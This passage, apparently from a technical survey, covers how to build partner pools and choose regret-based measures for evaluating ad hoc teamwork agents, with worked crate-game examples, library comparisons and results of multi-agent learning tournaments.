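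Self-play also finds some conventions more often than others. In a separate experiment, Sriraman and colleagues used four conventions with equal rewards, made up of one, one, two and six compatible actions. Self-play produced mostly agents that used the largest convention. An agent trained with this population scored much worse with an even mixture of partners than one trained with a rebalanced population, and rebalancing improved returns by up to 40%. A test pool can also contain too many partners from one convention. Choosing a convention first and then a partner within it gives each convention equal weight, but a tester with data on how often real partners use each convention should use those frequencies instead.

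To estimate the best achievable return, the researchers pair each partner with fixed agents from every convention in its set and take the highest return. A more flexible agent might do better, so the true maximum may be higher than this estimate.

Training a partner with several conventions does not guarantee that it adapts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that a single best response to a population tends to become a "static generalist policy" that behaves much the same with every teammate. A tester should pair each trained partner with a scripted agent for every convention in its set and confirm that the partner follows each convention. Switching the scripted agent to another convention halfway through an episode shows whether the partner can adapt a second time or only once.

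These partners test whether an agent can discover what a new partner can do. But their response to behaviour outside their training set is largely accidental. If they trained only with committed partners, they may also have learned to wait, as NestRL's adaptive partners did.

Hand-coded partners avoid some of this uncertainty. Sriraman and colleagues call theirs "stubborn tit-for-tat" agents. In the matrix game, each partner has a default action and one alternative, drawn from eight actions, which gives 56 possible combinations. In the rendezvous task, the partner drives towards a default landmark for a fixed period, then switches if the tested agent is closest to another landmark in its set. In Task-Relay, the partner can complete one or two of the five manufacturing methods.

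Because the matrix-game version never switches back, a single exploratory action can lower the team's score for the rest of the run. In the three-door game, if its default were the left door and its alternative the right, one exploratory move to the right would reduce the score from 10 points per crate to 6 for the rest of the run. This is a good test of careless exploration, but a tester measuring leadership more generally should also include partners that can change back, such as bounded-memory responders.

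### Partners that keep learning

A learning partner's behaviour can depend on everything the tested agent has done since the partner was last reset. To make the test repeatable, a tester has to specify the partner's learning algorithm, its learning rate, how it explores, how often it updates, what experience it starts with and when its memory is cleared.

What the partner learns from can matter as much as how fast it learns. In the two-door crate game, a partner using fictitious play learns from the tested agent's actions. After ten crates on the right, it joins the tested agent on the left once the agent has gone there seven times. Another partner might learn only from its own rewards. It keeps an average score for each door, with a learning rate of 0.1, and starts with 6 for the right and 0 for the left. It chooses the door with the higher score 90% of the time and a random door otherwise.

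If the tested agent keeps going left, this partner's score for the right falls but never drops below its score of 0 for the left. The partner therefore tries the left only by chance, on 5% of crates, and there is a 36% probability that it never does in 20 crates. A first success raises its score for the left only to 1, while its score for the right takes 18 failures to fall below that. A tested agent that leads patiently may therefore succeed with the first partner and fail with the second, so a pool with only one of them would give a misleading result.

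When the partner is a simple learner, the tester can still calculate the best achievable return. A partner using fictitious play responds only to how often the tested agent has used each door, so a 20-crate run has just 231 possible combinations of crates moved and left-hand choices. If the partner updates a neural network, the tester can only estimate the maximum by training agents against it, restarting the partner's learning for every attempt.

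*Few-Shot Teamwork* (2022) offers one way to test agents with learning partners. It combines groups of agents that trained separately, lets the whole team practise for a limited number of steps, and then scores the team. The score measures what the team has learned but not the reward it lost during practice, so a tester who cares about both should record returns during practice too. The researchers choose the learning algorithm for the whole team, whereas in an ad hoc version the developers of the tested agent would control only that agent's algorithm.

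Only learning partners test whether an agent can cope with a partner whose behaviour changes through its own learning rule. They also add noise, because each run can develop differently. Results with one algorithm and learning rate may not extend to others.

### What JaxAHT and ICRL4AHT supply

Two recent libraries, *JaxAHT* and ICRL4AHT, supply ready-made partners. Jing and colleagues built ICRL4AHT as a benchmark for agents that adapt by reading a record of past play.

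| | JaxAHT | ICRL4AHT |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Foraging, Overcooked, Hanabi | OvercookedV2 |
| Test partners | Hand-written programs, trained agents, models built from human play | Four families of hand-written programs |
| Check on diversity | Returns with one another's best responses; differences in recorded play | How often two policies choose different actions |
| Check on attainable return | Estimated best return for each partner | Comparison with an agent that acts at random |
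| Adaptive partners | Some Hanabi programs are reactive; no partner is described as learning | None, by design |

JaxAHT has the more varied collection. Its foraging programs follow 12 strategies, such as taking food in a set order or going for whichever item is closest to the teammate. Its Overcooked programs specialise in onions or plates or do the whole job, and eight programs play Hanabi. The developers also trained partners with four algorithms and, for foraging, built a human-like partner from 1,299 games that 180 people played with bots.

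The library's diversity checks do not measure adaptivity. The cross-play check tests whether partners require different responses, which can be true even if none of them reacts to the tested agent. In the other check, a classifier learns to identify each pair of partner and best response from their joint play. It distinguishes the pairs easily, but this could partly reflect how the best responses behave, or small differences in route that do not affect coordination.

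A tester can check whether a partner adapts by bringing the team to the same state through two different histories and comparing the partner's action probabilities, which will be identical if its behaviour is fixed. Some of JaxAHT's Hanabi programs should pass as adaptive because they track earlier hints, but they give and read hints by the same rules whatever convention the tested agent uses. Any trained partners with memory need to be checked individually.

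JaxAHT can also help a tester build adaptive partners. Its training code can produce a best response to any chosen group of the teammates it includes, which is the last step of the *ConventionPlay* procedure. Training is fast enough to make a large pool of partners practical. The developers trained 300 copies of one agent for 3 million steps each in 126 minutes on a single graphics processor, and they estimate that an older implementation would take about 202 hours. The teammates used to train these partners should not also be used to train the tested agent.

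ICRL4AHT uses its 80 trained partners only in training and its hand-written partners only in the test. Jing and colleagues rank the four test families by how much of the cooking they can do without help. We can learn little about teamwork from the two ends of this scale. With the most capable family, both main methods scored 40 on four of the six familiar layouts, and an agent acting at random scored between 35 and 40. With the least capable family, both methods scored 0 on the same four layouts.

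An estimate of the best return achievable with each partner would make these scores easier to interpret. A score of 0 might mean that the tested agent failed to adapt, or that no agent could have earned much with that partner. An agent that scores 40 in every episode shows no improvement, but it may have had no room to improve. Jing and colleagues also measure adaptation as the average return in the last 20 episodes minus the average in the first 20. With a partner that adapts, this measure would combine both agents' improvement, so the tester would need a run with a fixed version of the same partner for comparison.

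### A partner pool for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company is developing a loading robot for warehouses that already own one robot from another maker. The two robots move 100 crates per shift through the three doors described earlier. When they choose the same door, they earn 10, 8 or 6 points a crate, depending on the door. Most warehouses currently use the right-hand door, so each run starts just after both robots have used it. The company expects its robot to work with some partners that never change, some that supervisors reprogram mid-shift, and some that respond to their partner in various ways.

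The company wants to compare two candidates, the follower and the prober. The follower always repeats its partner's previous choice. The prober goes left for the first six crates, to see whether its partner will join it, and then behaves like the follower. The table shows each candidate's points with one partner of each kind.

| Partner | Best possible | Follower | Prober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed control: always goes right | 600 | 600 | 564 |
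| Scheduled: right for 50 crates, then left | 800 | 790 | 754 |
| Bounded memory: best response to the last five choices | 980 | 600 | 980 |
| Limited: goes right until it sees the middle door used, then uses that; cannot go left | 792 | 600 | 564 |
| Learner: fictitious play, with 20 earlier crates on the right | 870 | 600 | 564 |

The fixed control starts at the same door as the other partners and is equally reliable, so it shows what each candidate would earn if the partner never changed. The follower earns 600 with the control and with each of the three adaptive partners. That is the maximum possible with the control, but only 61% of the maximum with the bounded-memory partner. If the pool contained only the first two partners, the company would choose the follower.

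The prober earns nothing extra with the limited partner because it never tries the middle door. It also stops probing too early with the learner, which needs to see 13 left-hand choices before it switches. Probing for 14 crates would raise the prober's score with the learner to 870, but it would then score 84 points less than the follower with each of the fixed, scheduled and limited partners.

A full pool would vary each of these partners. The company could use memories of one to ten crates, random switching times, every pair of doors and all three starting doors. It should add trained networks to the hand-coded limited partners, and include a learner that relies on its own rewards as well as fictitious play. Every adaptive partner should have a fixed control that starts at the same door. The company should also adjust the prober with a separate set of partners, so that the final test uses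 only new ones.

The choice between the two candidates depends on how common each kind of partner is. The prober scores 380 points more than the follower with the bounded-memory partner and 36 fewer with each of the others. If a fraction p of the robots in customers' warehouses resemble the bounded-memory partner, the prober is better on average when 380p is greater than 36(1 − p), or when p is above about 9%.

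## Choosing a measure when partners respond

Raw points were enough for the warehouse company, which wanted to know which robot would earn more points with its customers' machines. They are less useful for judging how well an agent handled a particular partner, because a low score may be due to a weak partner. If the partner adapts, the agent may also have led it to act in a way that left few points to earn.

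In the two-door crate game, the follower earns 120 points with both the right-goer and the copier. The two runs have identical records because both robots go right 20 times in each. But 120 is the most any agent can earn with the right-goer, whereas an agent can earn 190 with the copier. A measure calculated only from the record of play must give the follower the same score in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs to know what the partner would have done if the agent had behaved differently.

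### External regret and policy regret

Regret is the difference between what an alternative would have earned and what the agent did earn. Suppose a repeated game lasts T rounds, and in round t the agent plays a_t, the partner plays b_t and the team earns G(a_t, b_t). External regret is

R_ext = max_a Σ_t G(a, b_t) − Σ_t G(a_t, b_t).

The first sum replaces the agent's actions with a single fixed action but leaves the partner's actions as they were. Policy regret is

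R_pol = max_{e ∈ E} Σ_t G(e_t, b_t^e) − Σ_t G(a_t, b_t),

where E is a set of alternative strategies, e_t is what alternative e plays in round t, and b_t^e is what the partner would have played if it had met e from the start. If either player acts at random, we take the expected value of each sum. With a fixed-behaviour partner in a repeated game, b_t^e is the same as b_t, so the two measures agree when E contains only the fixed actions.

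The table applies both to the follower, with the two doors as the alternatives.

| Partner | Follower's points | Best door, partner's choices unchanged | Best door, partner responds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 120 | 120 | 190 | 0 | 70 |

Arora and colleagues argued in 2012 that external regret loses much of its meaning when the other side adapts. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing different actions while the other player still reacted to the real ones, which is impossible. An agent can also keep its external regret low by making the alternatives score badly. Suppose an agent chooses doors, and its robot partner stops working for good after three failed crates. If the agent causes those failures, it earns nothing more, but its external regret stops growing because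 no door would earn anything once the robot has stopped.

External regret can also be high for an agent that could not have done better. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, describe a game in which an agent earns 1/2 for repeating the action it played in the last two rounds. If it breaks the run, it earns 1 but gets 0 in the next round whatever it does. Since every 1 is followed by a 0, no strategy can average more than 1/2 in the long run, and an agent that repeats one action forever averages exactly that. Yet its external regret grows by 1/2 every round, because the other action would have earned 1 each time given the same history.

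### One mistake with a grim-trigger partner

Loftin and Oliehoek show how far the two measures can diverge. They use the same payoffs as in the fictitious-play example: 2 for a1 with b1 or a2 with b2, 0 for a1 with b2 or a2 with b1, and 1 whenever the partner plays b3. The partner follows a "grim trigger" strategy. It plays b1 until the agent plays a2, then plays b3 for the rest of the game.

If the agent tries a2 in the first round, it earns 0 in that round, because the partner is still playing b1, and 1 in every later round.

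| | Over T rounds | Over 100 rounds | Long-run average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff | T − 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Always a1, partner's actions unchanged | T + 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Always a1, partner responds | 2T | 200 | 2 |
| External regret | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy regret | T + 1 | 101 | 1 |

External regret counts only one small mistake by the agent, because every action earns 1 once the partner has settled on b3. Policy regret counts that mistake as losing the agent half of what it could have earned.

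The agent may have had no way to avoid this. Another grim-trigger partner does the reverse, playing b2 until the agent plays a1. The agent cannot tell the two partners apart before its first move, and either first action is a permanent mistake with one of them. Its best option is to pick a1 or a2 with equal probability and keep playing it, which earns an average of 3/2 with either partner and leaves a policy regret of 1/2 per round. Positive policy regret therefore does not prove that the agent played badly. Some of it may come from not knowing the partner, so in this game a tester should compare an agent's regret per round with 1/2 rather than zero.

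Loftin and Oliehoek also define a more forgiving measure, open-ended regret:

R_oe = max_{e ∈ E} inf_h V(e | h) − V(agent).

Here V(agent) is the agent's long-run average payoff, and V(e | h) is what alternative e would average if it took over after history h. The formula uses the worst history for each alternative. With the grim-trigger partner, the trigger has already gone off in the worst history, so each alternative averages 1 and the agent that slipped has an open-ended regret of 0. An agent that played a1 throughout has a regret of −1, which is better than 0. With the copier, going left averages 10 points a crate after any history, so the follower's open-ended regret is 4 a crate, the same as its long-run policy regret. The measure does not penalise an agent for permanent damage from early exploration, but it does penalise an agent for missing an opportunity that remains open.

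### Which alternatives to include

Adding strategies to E can raise policy regret but never lower it, so a reported value means little without the list of alternatives. In the three-action leading game from the previous section, with a partner that remembers one round and starts at b0, an agent that always plays a2 earns 0 in the first round and 40 in each later round. Over three rounds or more, no other fixed action earns as much, so the agent's policy regret relative to fixed actions is zero. The gradual route through a1 earns 3 points more, but it is included in the comparison only if E contains strategies that change their action.

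In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a version of regret with much stronger alternatives, which can react to the history of play and change over time. They have to limit how much the alternatives change and how much both sides remember, because without these limits the regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game whatever the agent does.

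Definitions of policy regret also differ in how far back they change the agent's behaviour. For each round, Arora and colleagues (2018) replace only the agent's last m actions. They prove that low external regret then implies low policy regret if both players' learning algorithms are suitably stable, meaning that changing one player's last few actions has little effect on what the other does next. This is reassuring about short-term reactions, but the definition can miss the benefit of patiently leading a partner over a longer period.

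For example, suppose both robots go right for 20 crates and the partner uses fictitious play with no earlier experience. If the agent had gone left from the start, the partner would have switched to left on the second crate and the agent would have earned 190 points instead of 120, so the policy regret is 70. With m = 5, the comparison for each crate supposes that the agent went right until five crates ago and has gone left since then. From the twelfth crate onwards, five crates are too few to make the partner switch, so the alternative earns nothing. It totals 100 points over the whole run, less than the agent earned, so the measured regret is zero.

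### Running the alternatives

The record of one run does not contain the partner's responses to other strategies, so a tester has to produce them.

1. Save the partner as it stands before the first round, including its weights, counts, stored experience and the state of its learning algorithm.
2. Run the tested agent for the full length of the test and add up the return.
3. Restore the partner and run an alternative from the first round for the same length of time. Do this for every alternative in E.
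4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different random seeds and average the returns.
5. Take the alternative with the highest average, run it again with new seeds, and subtract the tested agent's average from the new result.

The fresh runs in step 5 are necessary because the highest of several noisy averages is usually high partly by luck. If ten alternatives are equally good and each average has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average.

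Each alternative has to start in the first round. If a tester lets the agent set off the grim trigger and then switches to "always a1" at round 51, that alternative earns 1 a round and the measurement doesn't include the agent's mistake.

With software partners, the main limit is computation. A 20-crate run with two doors has 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices, and a computer can try them all with a simple deterministic partner. If the partner trains a neural network during the test, trying just 12 alternatives with 20 seeds each takes 240 complete learning runs. Testers will usually have to compare the learner with a short list of alternatives, and the regret measured against that list is a lower bound on the regret against all possible strategies.

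*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a shortcut for partners whose behaviour in each episode depends only on the agent's last m policies. The partner's response settles once an alternative policy has run for m episodes, and the definition compares the agent's return with the best settled return. This comparison ignores any return lost while the partner is still adjusting. In the crate game, going left with a settled copier earns 200 points over 20 crates, but no agent can earn more than 190 when the copier starts on the right.

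People remember the first run, so a tester cannot return them to their state before the first round. The tester can instead randomly assign people to the tested agent or an alternative and compare the group averages, but this is a weaker measure. If half the participants always go left and half always go right, the best door for each person earns 8 points a crate on average, while the best single door for the whole group earns 5, so the group comparison understates individual regret by 3 points a crate. A tester can restart a software model of a person, but the result then describes the model rather than the person.

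### Dividing by a trained best response

If E contains every possible policy, policy regret is the gap between the tested agent's return and a best response's. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap "cooperative regret", and *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) defines regret the same way for each test scenario. *JaxAHT* instead divides the tested agent's return by a best response's, as described earlier.

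The best achievable return can vary greatly between partners. In Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen, Wang and colleagues estimate it at 96.9 with a scripted teammate that only handles onions and 285.9 with the strongest trained teammate. A return of 90 is therefore 93% of the estimated best with the first and 31% with the second. The ratio weights all partners equally, whereas the gap gives more weight to partners with whom more return can be lost.

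Both measures depend on the estimated best return. If a partner's true maximum is 200 and the trained best response reaches only 160, an agent that earns 140 scores 0.88 instead of 0.70. The error can also change a ranking if the estimate is worse for some partners than for others. In the example below, the true maximum is 200 with both partners, but the estimate for partner B is only 100.

| Agent | Return with partner A | Return with partner B | True average score | Estimated average score |
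|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 180 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Y | 120 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, some tested agents beat the trained best responses. The developers think this happened because a best response learns from scratch with one teammate, who may be hard to learn with, while the tested agents had practised with many teammates and could transfer what they had learned. They suggest starting best-response training from agents that are already generally capable.

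*JaxAHT* and *ROTATE* raise a partner's bound whenever an agent exceeds it. This keeps scores at or below 1, but the bound is still only the best return seen so far, and a strong new agent can lower the scores of all earlier agents by raising it. Testers should publish the bounds with the scores and recalculate old scores before comparing them with new ones.

The estimate of the best response is likely to be worse when partners adapt. Wang and colleagues assume that teammates respond only to the current state, so each episode is a fresh attempt at the same problem. If the partner instead learns throughout a 50-episode test, the whole test is one attempt. With 400 steps per episode, a budget of 10 million training steps allows 25,000 attempts with a fixed partner but only 500 with the learner. Underestimating the best response inflates the tested agent's normalised score, which can hide some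 of the performance the agent loses when its partners adapt. Including hand-written leading strategies among the candidates for best response is an easy safeguard.

### Adaptation regret and the Hanabi study

A single return for the whole test also hides how quickly an agent improves. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2023. If C_ij^t is the score of learner i with partner j in episode t, and C_j* is an upper bound on the score with that partner, adaptation regret over T episodes is

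R_T(i, j) = T C_j* − E[Σ_t C_ij^t].

On a graph of score against time, regret is the area between the learner's curve and the upper bound. Nekoei and colleagues used the maximum Hanabi score of 25 as the bound, but suggest the partner's best-response or self-play score as alternatives. When regret is a plain average over the same partners, the choice of bound cannot change which learner ranks first, because the bound cancels when we subtract one learner's regret from another's.

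The researchers assembled three pools of five partners from agents trained with different algorithms. They measured a pool's strength as the average of C_j*/25, and its diversity as 1 minus the average cross-play score divided by 25. All three pools had a strength of at least 0.94, and their diversity ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. In the least diverse pool, an agent trained by off-belief learning scored 24 with itself but between 3 and 8 with the other four. Off-belief learning was at the time a leading method for zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with independently trained agents at the first meeting.

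Each learner then practised with one fixed partner at a time for up to 10 million episodes. All the methods, including those built for zero-shot coordination, needed millions of episodes to adapt well. In most cases, agents pre-trained with independent Q-learning, where each agent treats the others as part of its environment, adapted as quickly as the off-belief agent. In the most diverse pool, the two performed equally well at first, then the Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 episodes and the off-belief agent was ahead after 200,000.

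The comparison may favour the Q-learning agents, because every learner used independent Q-learning during practice, regardless of how it had been trained before. Practice settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of games played in parallel also made a significant difference. The results therefore reflect both the pre-trained agent and the way it practised.

The length of the test can also affect which agent ranks higher. Suppose one Hanabi agent scores 20 every game, while another scores 5 in each of its first 20 games and 24 from then on. If regret is measured against an upper bound of 25, the steady agent has lower total regret in tests shorter than 95 games, and the improving agent has lower total regret in longer tests. Nekoei and colleagues found that the score at the first meeting can dominate the total, so they also report scores after 0, 20,000, 200,000 and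 2 million episodes.

Nekoei and colleagues left learning partners to future work. With such a partner, T times the best score is usually out of reach, because the partner needs time to learn. In the three-door warehouse example, the best door earns 10 points a crate, but no agent can earn more than 870 points over 100 crates with the fictitious-play partner. A bound of 1,000 would give every agent at least 130 points of regret because the partner learns slowly. The best total return achievable with a restarted partner is a fairer bound, and with it adaptation regret becomes policy regret.

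### Adaptation since the Hanabi study

Later work has improved both how well agents play with new partners at first and how quickly they adapt. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that an agent called R3D2 cooperates successfully with agents trained by different algorithms, although it learned through self-play. The paper attributes this to a more abstract representation of the game and a suitable network. This result weakens one argument for measuring adaptation in Hanabi, that no agent could be expected to do well with every expert partner from the start.

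*CooT* (2025) tested an agent that adapts by reading a record of its recent episodes with a partner, using five Overcooked kitchens with 10 to 15 unseen partners in each. The agent improved within the first 15 episodes and kept its gains over the remaining 35, while PACE improved only marginally. *CooT* also switched partners partway through and measured how long the agent took to reach the return it would have had with the new partner from the outset. Fifteen episodes is far fewer than the millions reported for Hanabi, but the two games are very different, so the figures do not show how much of the difference came from the method.

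Fast adaptation of this kind is not yet reliable. In a newer version of Overcooked, Jing and colleagues tested two other methods that learn from a record of play. When they replaced the hand-written test partners with unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning, the agents scored moderately better on familiar layouts but still did not improve much during the interaction.

In these tests of adaptation, the partners either stayed fixed or changed when the experimenters replaced them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which responds to the Hanabi study, also uses fixed partners. These are models of human players, and the agent adapts beforehand from a small sample of games. Few studies have measured how quickly agents adapt to partners that are also learning.

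### Older criteria for learners

Game theorists and AI researchers had proposed criteria for learning agents long before these benchmarks, and Shoham and colleagues reviewed them in 2006. Many proofs concerned convergence, meaning that play settles, usually into an equilibrium where neither player gains by changing alone. But two robots in the crate game that settle on the right have also converged, and they score only 6 points a crate when they could score 10.

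In 2001, Bowling and Veloso added a second requirement to convergence: an agent must reach a best response if the other player's strategy becomes stationary. The follower in the crate game meets this requirement with any partner that keeps to one door. Shoham and colleagues considered the two criteria too weak because many opponents never become stationary, and too strong because an exact best response may be infeasible.

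In 2005, Powers and Shoham proposed that an agent should come close to the best achievable payoff with a specified class of partners, do well with copies of itself, and earn at least a guaranteed minimum with any other partner. If the class includes partners that remember one round, the follower fails the first requirement, because it earns 6 points a crate with the copier instead of 10.

The guaranteed minimum is the highest average that an agent can secure whatever its partner does. In the crate game, an agent that goes left with probability q averages 10q with a left-goer and 6(1 − q) with a right-goer. These are equal at q = 0.375, so the guaranteed minimum is 3.75 points a crate. Although this measure assumes the worst of the partner, it is relevant to teammates because they can also do badly together. Two copiers that start at different doors swap forever and earn nothing, which is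 less than they would earn by choosing doors at random.

Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers often left their goals implicit, which made results hard to compare. They separated five aims: computing equilibria, describing how people and animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, designing a whole team of learners, and designing one agent to earn a high reward among others. Ad hoc teamwork falls between the last two, because the payoff is shared but the designer controls only one agent. They argued that a single agent should be judged by the reward it earns with a realistic class of partners, and that convergence is not a goal in itself.

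They also objected to low external regret as a criterion because it ignores the possibility of teaching the other player. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this criterion requires an agent to defect every time. Liu and colleagues illustrate the objection with a version in which two players who always defect each earn 0.2 a round, while two who use tit-for-tat each earn 0.6. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It still has high external regret, because defecting would have earned more if the other player had kept cooperating anyway. Under the measure that Liu and colleagues propose, which accounts for the other player's reaction, tit-for-tat's average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

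Specifying a class of partners is difficult when the partners learn. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that a learner's strategy can depend on its beliefs about the tested agent, so a designer needs to know those beliefs to list the possible partners. They suggest limiting the class to partners whose adaptation is rational given some plausible belief. This would exclude a grim-trigger partner that was certain the agent would always play a1, because simply playing b1 would earn it just as much with less effort.

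### Matching the measure to the question

A test often needs more than one of these measures. Studies that let several learners play each other also report welfare, fairness and how often play reaches equilibrium. These three measures describe the group more than the tested agent.

| Question | Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much will the team earn in use? | Raw return | Partners in realistic proportions |
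| How much of the achievable return did the agent get with each partner? | Return divided by a best response's return | A good estimate of the best response, trained with a restarted partner |
| Would a different fixed action have earned more if the partner had acted the same? | External regret | The record of play and the payoff table |
| Would a different strategy have drawn a better response from the partner? | Policy regret | A partner that can be restarted, and a stated list of alternatives |
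| Leaving aside permanent damage from early mistakes, did the agent find a good strategy? | Open-ended regret | The long-run return of each alternative after the worst possible history |
| How much does the agent lose while it adapts? | Adaptation regret, with scores at several times | Repeated episodes and a stated test length |
| How quickly does the agent recover when its partner changes? | Episodes needed to reach the normal return with the new partner | A known time of change and a run without the change |
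| Is the agent safe with partners it was not designed for? | Return compared with the guaranteed minimum | The payoff table and some deliberately awkward partners |

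## Running a tournament of learners and reading its results

In a tournament of learners, every algorithm plays with every other, so each is both a tested agent and a partner. The tester doesn't need a separate pool of partners, but each score depends on which algorithms took part.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, ran a tournament of this kind for ad hoc teams. They mixed five algorithms, which earlier studies had mostly tested with copies of themselves, in teams where every agent kept learning.

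### Five learning algorithms

| Algorithm | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| JAL (joint action learning) | Estimates how often the partner takes each action, then picks its own action with the highest expected payoff |
| CJAL (conditional joint action learning) | Does the same, but keeps a separate estimate of the partner's behaviour for each of its own actions |
| WoLF-PHC | Shifts its action probabilities gradually towards better-paying actions, and does so faster when it is doing badly |
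| Regret matching | Favours actions that would have earned more in the past, so that its external regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run |
| Nash Q-learning | Learns every player's payoffs and plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, whatever the others do |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash Q-learning needs more information than the other four learners because it has to observe its partners' payoffs.

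The difference between JAL and CJAL matters for the results. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that in 100 rounds both players cooperated 40 times, both defected 40 times, and each was the only one to defect 10 times. JAL uses the partner's overall cooperation rate of 50%, and calculates an expected payoff of 2 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. CJAL calculates a separate rate for each of its own actions. The partner cooperated 80% of the time when CJAL cooperated and 20% of the time when it defected, so the expected payoffs are 2.6 points from cooperating and 2.4 from defecting. JAL therefore defects and CJAL cooperates. If both players keep cooperating, each earns more than from mutual defection, but the outcome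 is not a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

### Games and matches

In the two-player games, each player has two actions and ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. There are 78 such games that differ by more than the labels of the players and actions. Both players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of them, the no-conflict games, and different favourites in the other 57, the conflict games. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added 500 random three-player games with eight outcomes each, and 98% of these games involved conflict. Most of the tournament therefore lacked the shared payoff that is usual in ad hoc teamwork. The no-conflict games come closest, although the players may still rank the other three outcomes differently.

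Each pair of algorithms played each two-player game 50 times, for 100,000 rounds each time. Each algorithm played 25 of these matches in each position. Otherwise, an algorithm could score well just because it had the better position in an unequal game.

The three-player games used a modified version of the 2010 evaluation procedure. For each game, the program drew two partners at random from the five algorithms, then used each of the five in turn as the third player.

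The algorithms learned payoffs at a constant rate of 0.1 and chose a random action 5% of the time, except for regret matching, which has its own settings. Constant rates let the agents keep adapting but violate the usual conditions for convergence proofs. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy kept the settings similar to simplify the comparison and acknowledged that these settings were probably not the best for every algorithm.

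### The eight criteria

| Criterion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Convergence rate | Share of matches in which the agent's action probabilities stay within 0.05 of their starting values throughout the last 20% of rounds |
| Final payoff | Average payoff in the last 20% of rounds |
| Welfare | Sum of all players' final payoffs |
| Fairness | Product of all players' final payoffs |
| Nash rate | Share of matches in which no player could raise its expected payoff by more than 5% by changing alone |
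| Pareto rate | Share of matches within a distance of 0.1 of an outcome where nobody can gain unless someone else loses |
| Welfare-optimal rate | Share of matches with welfare within 5% of the game's maximum |
| Fairness-optimal rate | Share of matches with fairness within 5% of the game's maximum |

For the same total, the product is higher when the two payoffs are closer. Two players who earn 3 each have the same welfare as players who earn 4 and 2, but their fairness is 9 instead of 8.

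The four rates for types of outcome use each player's average strategy over the last 20% of rounds, which can hide a failure to coordinate. The two copiers described earlier swap doors every round and never meet, but on average each goes left half the time. Two robots that chose doors independently with those probabilities would match in half the rounds, and neither could gain by changing alone. The copiers therefore count as having reached a Nash equilibrium, even though their final payoff is zero, so a tester should read the rates together with the final payoff.

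### Results of the 2012 tournament

The table gives the overall results as percentages, with payoffs as a share of the highest possible in each game.

| Algorithm | Converged | Payoff | Nash | Pareto | Welfare-optimal | Fairness-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 91.5 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| CJAL | 95.6 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| WoLF-PHC | 95.4 | 82.1 | 91.0 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 65.5 |
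| Regret matching | 90.6 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Nash Q-learning | 99.3 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 66.4 |

The payoffs all lie between 81.7% and 82.6%, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that there was no clear winner. The ranking depends on the criterion. CJAL had the highest Pareto rate and the lowest Nash rate, as expected of an algorithm that can settle on mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Regret matching had the highest Nash rate and the lowest payoff.

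Nash Q-learning did very well in the no-conflict games. It kept playing its part of an equilibrium until its partner joined in, much as a robot that always chooses left can lead a partner that copies it. This strategy was less effective in the conflict games, where Nash Q-learning had the second-lowest Nash rate even though it aimed for an equilibrium throughout.

CJAL has the highest overall payoff, which gives equal weight to the three sets of games, but it doesn't lead in any of them. JAL has the highest average in the no-conflict and three-player games, and Nash Q-learning has the highest in the conflict games. If every game counted equally instead, JAL would be narrowly ahead of CJAL. These gaps are too small to matter, but they show how averaging over games can produce a winner.

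Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested differences with paired t-tests at the 5% level. Five algorithms make ten pairs, so with eight criteria and three sets of games there are 240 possible comparisons. Even if the algorithms were equally good, about 12 would appear significant on average. A small difference on one criterion is therefore weak evidence. However, CJAL's lead in Pareto rate recurs in both the conflict games and the three-player games, where it is nearly tied with Nash Q-learning.

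Every algorithm in the tournament played only with learners, so the study does not measure how much tests with fixed teammates overstate performance.

The final payoffs also exclude the first 80,000 rounds of each match and, apparently, the effects of exploration. If two agents each choose randomly between two actions 5% of the time, even a perfectly coordinated pair can average at most about 3.93 out of 4 in a no-conflict game, but JAL's reported average was 3.99. The results therefore show what the algorithms eventually learned, but are little help in predicting how much they would earn with a new teammate over a short job.

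### MALT: simple Q-learning against more complex algorithms

In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown built a software testbed called MALT and ran a larger tournament with it. Eleven algorithms played each of 600 two-player games in all 121 ordered pairings, for a total of 72,600 matches. The games came from 13 families and gave each player between two and ten actions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and the scores cover the last 10,000.

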